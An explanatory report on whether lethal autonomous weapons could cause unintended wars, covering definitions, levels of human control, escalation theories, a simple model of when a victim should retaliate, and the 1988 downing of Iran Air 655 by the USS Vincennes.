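# Autonomous Weapons and Unintentional War: The Evidence on Accidental Escalation and the Rules That Might Prevent It

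## What autonomous weapons and unintentional war are

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. An unintentional war is one that no government decided to start and that results from accident, misreading or unauthorised action. Researchers and military officers have asked whether autonomous weapons could cause unintentional wars, and what rival armed forces might agree on beforehand to make that less likely.

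In a hypothetical case, the navies of two countries, A and B, are patrolling the same disputed strait during a tense week. A has stationed a line of uncrewed vessels there, armed with missiles and programmed to fire at any craft that comes within a fixed distance and matches a stored profile of an attacker. One night, a vessel fires at a frigate from B that had changed course to avoid a fishing boat, killing several sailors. Nobody in A ordered the shot, and A's duty officers learn of it from an automatic message. B's officers know only that one of A's weapons has hit their ship and that the rest of their squadron is within range of more of these vessels. They have minutes to advise their government. In that time, A's officers must find out what happened and decide whether to tell B that it was a mistake, which B may not believe.

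Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a similar scenario, a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes too close. The defender wants the vessels to fire on an intruder, but it is uncertain whether they will work as intended and whether the intruder believes they will. In the strait scenario, the vessel fires at a ship that was not attacking.

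### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual definitions depend on what a weapon does after activation, not on its appearance or how advanced its software is. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has used almost the same definition since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the current text describes a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Quotations differ slightly because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its January 2023 revision. States have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, and the Geneva talks that might produce one will run until at least 2028.

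Because the weapon is defined by function, it need not contain any artificial intelligence. A simple radar-seeking missile can qualify if it finds its own target. The definition also means that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews has explained. The officers in A knew which waters their vessels were guarding, but they did not know that the target would be a frigate and could not have known when it would be attacked.

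Unlike an autonomous weapon, a remotely piloted drone has a human pilot who watches its camera feed from a distance and decides when to fire. If a sailor ashore had watched the frigate on a screen and pressed a button, the shot in the strait would have been a human decision, even if a bad one. Some drones are partly autonomous. When Ukraine struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight path after losing the radio link and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

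Decision-support software sorts sensor data, proposes targets or drafts plans, while people and their weapons carry out the attack. Armed forces have put such systems into service, including the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in early 2026, a pace that AI-assisted systems helped it reach, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

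*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same strict oversight for advisory software and autonomous weapons wherever machine learning contributes to a decision to use lethal force, because advice can shape that decision even when the software doesn't carry it out. That is a reasonable basis for regulation, but the distinction is still useful for studying accidents. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a ship attacks it, while the same error by advisory software leads to an attack only if an officer acts on it.

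### Human in, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe human control in terms of a "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. Fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen, also have a human in the loop.

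With a human on the loop, a person can only watch the weapon and stop it. Aegis, the air-defence system on US cruisers and destroyers, has an automatic mode in which it fires at incoming aircraft and missiles that meet criteria set by the crew, unless the crew intervenes. Crews of Patriot, a land-based air-defence system, can either order each launch or let the system launch unless they stop it. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that were not attacking them. The case for such modes is that crews may not have time to order each shot. The pre-2023 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, so long as they did not select people as targets.

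The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces the automation to an American air-defence network of the late 1950s that generated tracks of reported targets and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then gave the order. Later the network could send updates directly to the defences, with no person in between.

A human is out of the loop when nobody takes part once the weapon is active. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s or early 1990s that flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. An earlier example is the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the US Navy developed in the 1980s. It was designed to be fired towards ships beyond the horizon and to search for a target with its own radar when it reached the area. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for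 the US Army War College, cites the judgement of the writer Paul Scharre that this was the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The Navy never fired one at an enemy.

Definitions of autonomous weapons vary. The Congressional Research Service uses "lethal autonomous weapon system" only for weapons that operate with the human out of the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons explicitly includes those that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers Aegis in its automatic mode. The broader definition is more useful for assessing the risk of an unintended clash, because both kinds of weapon fire unless someone prevents it.

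A weapon's place on this scale also depends as much on orders as on engineering. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive says users run it with the operator in the loop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions can switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attack as the mission changes. An officer on the frigate might not be able to tell from the missile's wreckage which mode the vessel had been in.

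The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, its term for one with a human in the loop, can be hard to apply. A weapon qualifies if an operator has selected either a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation sighted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks, and if it does, it is hard to argue that a person selected them.

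Deveraux objects to asking whether a human is in the loop. He argues that one always is, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, and that the question considers only the last moments before impact. He is right that responsibility begins earlier. But someone who only set the parameters beforehand cannot call off a mistaken shot, and the last moments matter a good deal in a crisis.

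### How a war can begin without a decision

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can lead to unintentional war in three ways. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, as when the vessel in the strait misidentifies a turning frigate as an attacker. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. For example, A might announce that it has switched its vessels to autonomous firing, hoping to show resolve and keep B away, but B takes the announcement as the first stage of an attack. Escalation can also start with an unauthorised act, as when a local commander in A doubles the firing distance without his superiors' permission and a vessel fires on a ship that would otherwise have passed unharmed.

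These routes can overlap. A deliberately placed its vessels in the strait, and only the shot was an accident. None of these routes amounts to a war by itself, because a war also requires B to respond and A to respond in turn.

The Pentagon calls a mistaken attack an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Deveraux quotes former deputy defence secretary Robert Work's list of causes, which includes faulty design, inadequate testing, poor operator training, bad intelligence, malfunction and enemy action. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the last of these in a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, warning that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). An apparent mistake by A's vessel could therefore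 have been caused deliberately by someone else.

Several further terms describe what happens around the first shot.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A crisis in the strait would become unstable if each navy believed that the other's uncrewed vessels could sink its whole squadron in one salvo, because the side that waited might have nothing left to fire.

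Fault attribution is the victim's judgement of whether an attack was deliberate or a mistake, and whether a person or a machine was at fault. B's officers attribute fault when they tell their government that a software error probably caused the missile launch and that no admiral ordered it.

The response threshold is the probability that an attack was deliberate above which striking back is expected to do less harm than waiting. If B's officers judge that retaliating against a mistake would do three times as much harm as holding back under a real attack, they should be more than 75 per cent sure that A attacked deliberately before they retaliate.

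Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, A's watch officer reports an enemy attack because the screen labels the frigate hostile, although the camera shows it turning away. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when an officer on the frigate ignores a correct missile warning after two false alarms that week.

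### Why officers matter

Under US policy, the important human decision comes before the weapon is in action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a second Congressional Research Service note (2026), this means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a human in the loop. A commander or operator therefore chooses the mode, area and permitted targets, and those choices largely determine what the weapon will do when it meets a ship its designers did not expect.

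That person may not be very senior. Deveraux argues against reserving the authority to release autonomous weapons for the defence secretary. He would give it to a joint task force or division for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and to a brigade or even a battalion for less controversial ones. He argues that a weapon that needs approval from the top is of little tactical use. Under his proposal, a battalion's choice of settings could start an international crisis, a risk he does not dwell on.

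Officers are also the first to read the reports. In A they must work out why the vessel fired, and the software may give them little help. The Pentagon wants the people who work with its systems to be able to explain them, a requirement Deveraux calls ambitious for present machine-learning systems. Officers in B face the same question with less information. They then advise on the response, and a government with only minutes to decide is unlikely to have another account to compare with theirs.

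### What armed forces have fielded

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled 26 examples of AI-enabled or uncrewed military systems from public information covering 2019 to 2024. They listed 14 as deployed, including the Russian Lancet and Turkish Kargu loitering munitions, the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone and several command systems. The list is good evidence that such systems are in use in several countries. It is weaker evidence of autonomous attack, because it includes advisory software as well as weapons, and because a pilot may still choose the target for a drone that can pick its own.

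Reports of particular attacks have the same weakness. In the most disputed case, a 2021 UN report described the use of a Kargu-2 in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Russia has used the V2U loitering munition since February 2025, and most of what outsiders know about its ability to select targets comes from Ukrainian intelligence. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten drones cut off from communications had found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves.

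A month later a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. If it had no antenna, nobody could have approved the attack in flight. The wreckage as described does not show whether the drone chose its target or flew to one that its crew had loaded before launch.

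The United States discloses more about its rules for autonomous weapons than about the weapons themselves. Its policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive weapon with a human out of the loop, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied having any in the field. Congress requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, but it goes to the defence committees, which need not publish it.

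In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalize to the rest, and the sample included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons.

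The American rules are changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version had already removed the need for senior-level review of supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they target equipment and not people. A missile-defence gun on an uncrewed patrol vessel would probably be exempt. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, and that the Army issued guidance the next day to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

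## Arguments about how autonomous weapons change a crisis

Armed forces are adopting autonomous weapons while theorists still disagree about how these weapons would affect a crisis between two countries that both have them. In 2019 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published "When Speed Kills", an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject by the research institute GovAI, notes that the weapons can speed up military operations and can reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. Most other writers' arguments start from one of these two properties.

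Nearly all of this work is about hypothetical crises. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) uses five invented scenarios, based on real incidents, as illustrations. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) extrapolates from the Cold War and from remotely piloted drones. Altmann and Sauer belong to a group that campaigns for the control of military robots, and they favour a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. It is mainly about nuclear forces, but much of its reasoning applies to conventional ones. Horowitz ran a Pentagon office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024.

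### Speed and the time to think

An armed force that waits for a person to approve each shot is slower to fire. Altmann and Sauer put the delay at up to a few seconds for the communication link and a few minutes for thought, and argue that many combat situations would not leave that long. If one side expects its opponent to remove the delay, it has a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer to keep their operators. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described this pressure in 2016. He said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to rely on machines.

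Losing minutes in a crisis matters because people use that time to catch errors. Altmann and Sauer point out that during the Cold War, American and Soviet officers could recheck false warnings of nuclear attack because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, similarly argues that human constraints have limited escalation in war and that complete automation removes them.

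Horowitz argues that leaders who believe they could lose a conventional war before they have time to decide anything may adopt riskier arrangements in advance, such as authorising subordinates to fire without asking. He is writing about nuclear launch, but B's government could respond to A's vessels in the same way, by letting each captain in the squadron decide when to shoot. He also argues that speed pushes decision-makers away from slow deliberation and towards quick, intuitive thinking, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he has warned that a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

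Horowitz argues that software could also give leaders longer to consider their response by recognising a missile launch sooner. The crew of B's frigate might learn of an incoming missile half a minute earlier, but they gain no time to think if they use the half minute to fire sooner. Distance also limits how fast a crisis can move. The vessels in the strait can exchange fire in seconds, but A's other warships still need hours or days to arrive, and the two governments can talk in the meantime. Speed is therefore most dangerous between forces already within range of each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that AI is unlikely to transform strategy by itself and will mainly add to the time pressure that other advanced weapons already create.

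Commanders may also refuse to give up control. Horowitz argues against the pessimists that armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly, and like to keep full control of them. In the United States, the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to adopting it. Horowitz adds that people make fatal mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, so replacing some people with algorithms might improve performance.

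Horowitz suggests that optimists and pessimists may each be right at different times. When a technology is new, people often expect more of it than it can deliver and stop looking for its errors. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Experience later brings their expectations into line with its performance. The worst period comes when people are enthusiastic enough to field a system but researchers have not yet solved its reliability problems. Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through such a cycle.

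The model also does not specify who makes the decision. Horowitz expects some autocrats to accept more automation than other leaders because they distrust their own soldiers, although they also dislike delegating power. He mentions in a footnote that cautious officers may clash with governments that want to move fast. The American fielding orders of autumn 2026 put pressure on officers to move fast.

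### Tying one's own hands

A threat does not deter anyone who expects the government making it to back down. A government could make its threat more credible by giving the response to a machine that nobody can stop. Leys imagines the United States placing autonomous weapons near the Korean border and programming them to strike North Korean targets once a certain number of North Korean troops had crossed. To convince South Korea that it would not call off the strike, Washington would have to design the weapons to cut all communication with American commanders at the moment of attack.

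The feature that makes this threat credible also makes an accident hard to stop. Leys notes that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set off the weapons and start a war the United States did not want, even where there might otherwise have been no crisis.

The threat may also fail to convince the enemy. Altmann and Sauer observe that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can be a single software setting, so the two may look identical from outside. If A announces that no officer can override its vessels, B cannot check this, and if B is sceptical it might test the claim by sending a ship closer. A would then have accepted the whole risk of an accident for very little deterrence. Sacks's blockade of uncrewed vessels has the same weakness.

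Horowitz replies that leaders usually try to avoid committing themselves in advance, because they want to control each step of an escalating conflict. This is convincing for a device deliberately made unstoppable, but less so for weapons that become unstoppable during a war. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China fight briefly in the South China Sea and destroy much of each other's satellite communications. The United States has already ordered a few autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and it can no longer contact them. Two weeks later the two sides agree a ceasefire, and during the peace talks one of the submarines sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot recall the submarines until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off negotiations.

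Leys takes from the economist Thomas Schelling the principle that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, because an enemy has little reason to stop fighting if stopping does not make it safe. Some Japanese soldiers fought on after 1945 because they had not heard of the surrender, but they did little harm, so Japan's promise of peace still held. An autonomous armed submarine that missed an order to stop could do far more harm in a shipping lane, making such a promise harder to believe. This is plausible because armed forces want autonomy partly for conditions in which an enemy has cut their communications.

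### Signals that a machine cannot send or read

Governments station small forces on an ally's territory partly to show that they would fight for it. Schelling argued that such troops could not stop a mass invasion, but that their deaths would make it impossible for their own government to stay out. Leys applies this to a hypothetical proposal to replace the American soldiers at the Korean border with robotic sentries. The sentries might be just as effective, but a president who did nothing after an attack on them would face much less political backlash at home. South Korea would have less reason to trust the American commitment and might build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons.

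Leys warns against taking this argument too far. If machines fight beside soldiers, the soldiers are still at risk, and the extra equipment may slightly strengthen the commitment. But Congress and the public may prefer to bring the soldiers home once a plausible replacement exists, whatever the Pentagon says about people and machines working together.

A machine can also misread what people are doing. B's frigate turned to avoid a fishing boat. A lookout on a crewed ship might have seen the boat or radioed the frigate to ask, but A's vessel could judge only by a fixed distance and a stored profile. Better software would reduce such errors but make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. Leys argues that an autonomous weapon will always be somewhat unpredictable, because an enemy with more adaptable weapons could exploit a perfectly predictable one. Its own commanders therefore cannot be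 sure how it will treat an unusual manoeuvre.

People misread manoeuvres too, and Leys accepts that nervous soldiers can start a skirmish. But he thinks commanders can predict how their soldiers will interpret the rules of engagement better than they can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. He gives no evidence for this, and it probably depends on the task. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that US Navy ships use as a last defence against missiles, does one narrow job, so its crew may well find it easier to predict than a frightened gunner. The same would not be true of a drone that patrols a crowded strait for a month.

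B's officers may also learn almost nothing about A's intentions from the missile that hit them. When a crewed warship fires, the other side can usually assume that an officer gave the order, but nobody can assume that about A's autonomous vessel. Horowitz also points out that a country has difficulty showing that a software failure was an accident.

### Hostile systems reacting to each other

The errors so far involve one machine and the people around it. Altmann and Sauer are more worried about two swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, facing each other at close range in a political crisis. Each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. One side's sensors might mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or a sudden movement for the start of an attack. If that side's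 swarm then evades or fires, the other side's sensors detect a real threat and its swarm fires back. The officers on both sides learn of the battle after it has begun. Neither side can test for this beforehand, because that would require the other's software.

Civilian programs have already escalated by reacting to each other. Altmann and Sauer describe two Amazon sellers whose pricing programs responded to each other until, in April 2011, an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually stepped in, and nobody had bought the book. The 2010 stock-market flash crash did more damage, but the exchange had automatic rules for suspending trade and an authority to enforce them, whereas two navies in a strait have no such authority over them.

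Leys adds that experience may not make such encounters safer. Armed forces will keep replacing their systems to stay ahead, so lessons from an encounter between two systems may not apply to their successors. In the scenario where fighting begins in the South China Sea, an American autonomous aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have explained it, and each government accuses the other of provoking the war.

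Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines feel no fear or stress and have no instinct for self-preservation, so their designers can make them hold fire where a frightened crew would shoot. This advantage is real, but whether armed forces use it depends on what they would lose by waiting. If A's vessels are cheap and numerous, A can program them to hold fire until a missile has hit one of them. If they are A's only defence in the strait and B could sink most of them in one salvo, A's planners have a strong reason not to. The vessels would then fire early for the same military reason that a calm human commander might.

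Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of friendly fire at very high speed encourages armed forces to keep people in the chain of decisions. They limit their claim to cases in which both sides have autonomous weapons. In the strait, B's frigate has a human crew, so the exchange can stop after the first shot if the captain chooses not to return fire.

### A lower political cost of using force

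Leaders hesitate to use force when their own people may die. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons weaken this restraint, especially in democracies, and that autonomous ones will weaken it further because they are faster, smaller and harder to detect. They cite wargames to support their claim that remotely piloted drones have already had this effect.

Losing a machine is also less serious than losing a crew, so clashes could be easier to end. Leys imagines a Chinese drone harassing an American fighter over disputed islands. One of the four autonomous aircraft escorting the fighter calculates that the drone poses an imminent danger and rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols, but Leys thinks both would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He compares the public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January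 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

That could raise or lower the overall risk of war, depending on the proportions. If clashes became three times as frequent and each was half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would rise by half. The benefit also applies only when the losses are machines. A's vessel in the strait killed sailors, so B's government would face the same public anger as if a crewed ship had fired. A's government, which had lost nobody, might not realise how strong that anger was.

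Leys doubts that autonomy adds much to the temptation to attack in most cases, because stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let governments strike at little risk to their own personnel. Autonomy could matter more against an opponent whose air defences can shoot down crewed aircraft and slower drones but not stealthy autonomous ones. In his example, a president is considering whether to threaten airstrikes to protect a refugee camp from a dictatorship. Autonomous aircraft would make the threat less risky to carry out. That might save the refugees and make other American threats more believable, but it would also remove one reason for staying out of a war.

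### The advantage of striking first

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms make a crisis less stable by rewarding whoever attacks first. The swarms put no crew at risk, can be cheap enough to throw away, and can overwhelm defences by attacking from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which fighter aircraft can release in flight. Drones of this size could carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, but that may be enough to disable an antenna, a sensor or an air intake. Even if an attacker did not expect such a strike to disarm the enemy, the possibility of one would make both sides more nervous, particularly if the targets included a nuclear force's communications.

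Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features is radically new and that states do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. Their argument depends on the combination of these features and on defences failing to keep up. Engineers are working on lasers, microwaves and jammers, and even nets may stop small drones, but jamming the control link does not affect a drone that operates without one. Altmann and Sauer say it is still unclear whether drones or countermeasures will gain the advantage.

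Horowitz's discussion of mobile nuclear missile launchers gives a further reason for doubt. To destroy them in a surprise attack, a country would have to track all of them at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy was trying to hide them. A navy trying to destroy a dispersed fleet would face the same difficulties. Horowitz also suggests that uncrewed craft able to stay at sea or in the air for months could make a country more confident that it could still retaliate after being attacked first. A country with that confidence has less reason to shoot early. The effect on crisis stability therefore depends on whether a country's uncrewed forces are easier to destroy than the crewed forces they replace.

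### How sure the victim must be

B's officers can strike back after the missile hits, or they can wait. Let p be the probability that A attacked deliberately. Let L be B's loss from waiting if the attack was deliberate, because A's next salvo may sink the rest of the squadron. Let M be B's loss from striking back if the attack was a mistake, because B would then have turned an accident into a battle. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and striking back has an expected cost of (1 − p)M. B does better by striking back only if

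p > M/(L + M).

The right-hand side is the response threshold.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that M is 80 and L is 20. The threshold is 80/100, or 0.8, so B should be at least 80 per cent sure before it retaliates. Now suppose that both navies acquire swarms that could destroy a squadron in one salvo, so that L rises to 120. The threshold falls to 80/200, or 0.4. B's officers are no more aggressive or suspicious than before, but they should now act on much weaker evidence because waiting has become more dangerous. The threshold also falls if B can retaliate against uncrewed vessels alone, because M is then lower, although the retaliation is also milder.

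The officers must also estimate p. Let d be the chance of a deliberate attack during a crisis and a the chance of an accidental one, and assume for simplicity that the two do not happen together. Once an attack has taken place, the probability that it was deliberate is

p = d/(a + d).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that country A attacks country B deliberately and a 1% chance that it does so by accident. If B is attacked, the probability that the attack was deliberate is 50%. If A's new weapons malfunction more often and the chance of an accidental attack rises to 4%, that probability falls to 20%. Unreliable weapons cause more attacks, but they also give B more reason to believe that any particular attack was a mistake. If B should strike back only when the probability that an attack was deliberate is above 40%, it should strike back in the first case and wait in the second.

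### Malfunction as an excuse

This reasoning assumes that A's behaviour stays the same. If B tends to forgive malfunctions, A can attack on purpose and blame the software.

Leys shows why a victim or its allies might accept such a claim even without believing it. In his first scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet that is carrying prominent politicians through Turkish airspace. Russia says that the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check whether it did. Turkey demands military action from its NATO ally the United States, which does not want to fight Russia. The possibility of a malfunction allows the United States to call for inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries instead. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He argues that the truth of the claim may not matter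 to leaders who want to avoid war.

The next attacker may notice that the excuse worked. Suppose d rises to 0.03 because some deliberate attacks now pass as malfunctions, while a stays at 0.04. Then p is 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43. This is just above the threshold of 0.4, so B should again strike back. The last column of the table gives the chance that B retaliates against a real accident during the crisis if the threshold is 0.4.

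| Invented case | d | a | p | Strike back if threshold is 0.8? | Strike back if threshold is 0.4? | Chance of retaliating against a real accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weapons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | No | Yes | 0.01 |
| Unreliable weapons | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | No | No | 0 |
| Unreliable weapons, and attackers use the excuse | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.43 | No | Yes | 0.04 |

False claims of malfunction do the most harm to countries whose weapons really have malfunctioned. When attackers start falsely blaming malfunctions, B is four times as likely to retaliate against a real accident as it was when A's weapons were reliable. A could offer B the vessel's logs as proof, but A controls the software that wrote them. If B loses little by waiting and its threshold for retaliating stays at 0.8, it waits in all three cases.

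The calculation also assumes that B's government cares about A's intentions. Leys notes that leaders may hold a weapon's owner responsible even for an accidental attack, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. Such a government counts restraint as a loss even after an accident, so it may strike back when p is close to zero.

Nobody has measured L, M, d or a for two real navies, and small differences in them can reverse the result. If false claims raised d to 0.02 in the example instead of 0.03, p would be 0.33 and B should wait. We can work out the direction of each effect from theory, but some of the effects oppose one another, so we cannot tell whether autonomous weapons make war more likely overall without knowing the size of each. Altmann and Sauer write that swarms would certainly add to the risk of escalation when both sides have them, but they do not estimate by how much. Horowitz,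 writing about nuclear forces, thinks the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim either way. Leys suggests that researchers simulate the same crisis with and without autonomous weapons and compare the outcomes.

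## What past accidents with automated weapons show

Accident records provide some of the evidence that theory lacks. Armed forces have used highly automated air-defence weapons since the 1980s, and crews have killed people with them by mistake. Two cases are unusually well documented. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. People were involved in all three shootdowns, so none shows how a weapon behaves with no human in the loop.

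### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled service from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, for an F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, followed by his superiors' comments. Fogarty's team had the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, and could compare them with what the crew remembered.

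The crew had reasons to expect an attack. American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, and their rules of engagement did not require captains to wait until they were shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by airliners. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and the Vincennes was fighting the boats at close range when the airliner took off, 27 minutes behind schedule.

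| Time (GMT) | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:00 | An aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas | The crew labels it "unidentified, assumed hostile" |
| Next few minutes | A single military identification signal | An operator announces an F-14 |
| About 06:50 | The aircraft still climbing towards the ship | Captain Will Rogers learns of a possible attacker |
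| 06:53:45 | The aircraft about 15 nautical miles away, still climbing | Reports to Rogers of its range and altitude are still correct |
| Next 20 seconds | Still climbing | A petty officer calls out that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet | Rogers gives the order to fire |

The F-14 label came from the identification system, in which a ship sends out a query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. One console also showed a single reply in Mode II, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the console to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. One officer suggested the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the label.

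The false reports of descent are harder to explain. The petty officer's console would have shown the altitude rising, yet he shouted that it was falling, and three other crew members believed the same. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same figures on his screen but passed the report on without checking them. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on large displays that could not show altitude in real time. He had already refused that officer's request to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions typical of a fighter. By the time the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

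Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that it "may have been pivotal" and gave the air-defence officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and on his advice the defence secretary withdrew the censure.

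According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. In other words, Rogers would fire unless shown that the aircraft was harmless, because he believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

The disagreement between Crist and Crowe matters for autonomous weapons because software would not have panicked and would have used the correct altitude. If Crist was right, an autonomous Aegis might have spared the airliner, but if Crowe was right, software following the same rules of engagement would probably have fired too.

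The American government's first account was also wrong. On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988), and the ship's own situation report described a descending aircraft. No one could correct this until specialists in the United States had analysed the tapes, and Fogarty did not sign his report until 28 July. Only the side that had fired held the evidence of its mistake, though Fogarty did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

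### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

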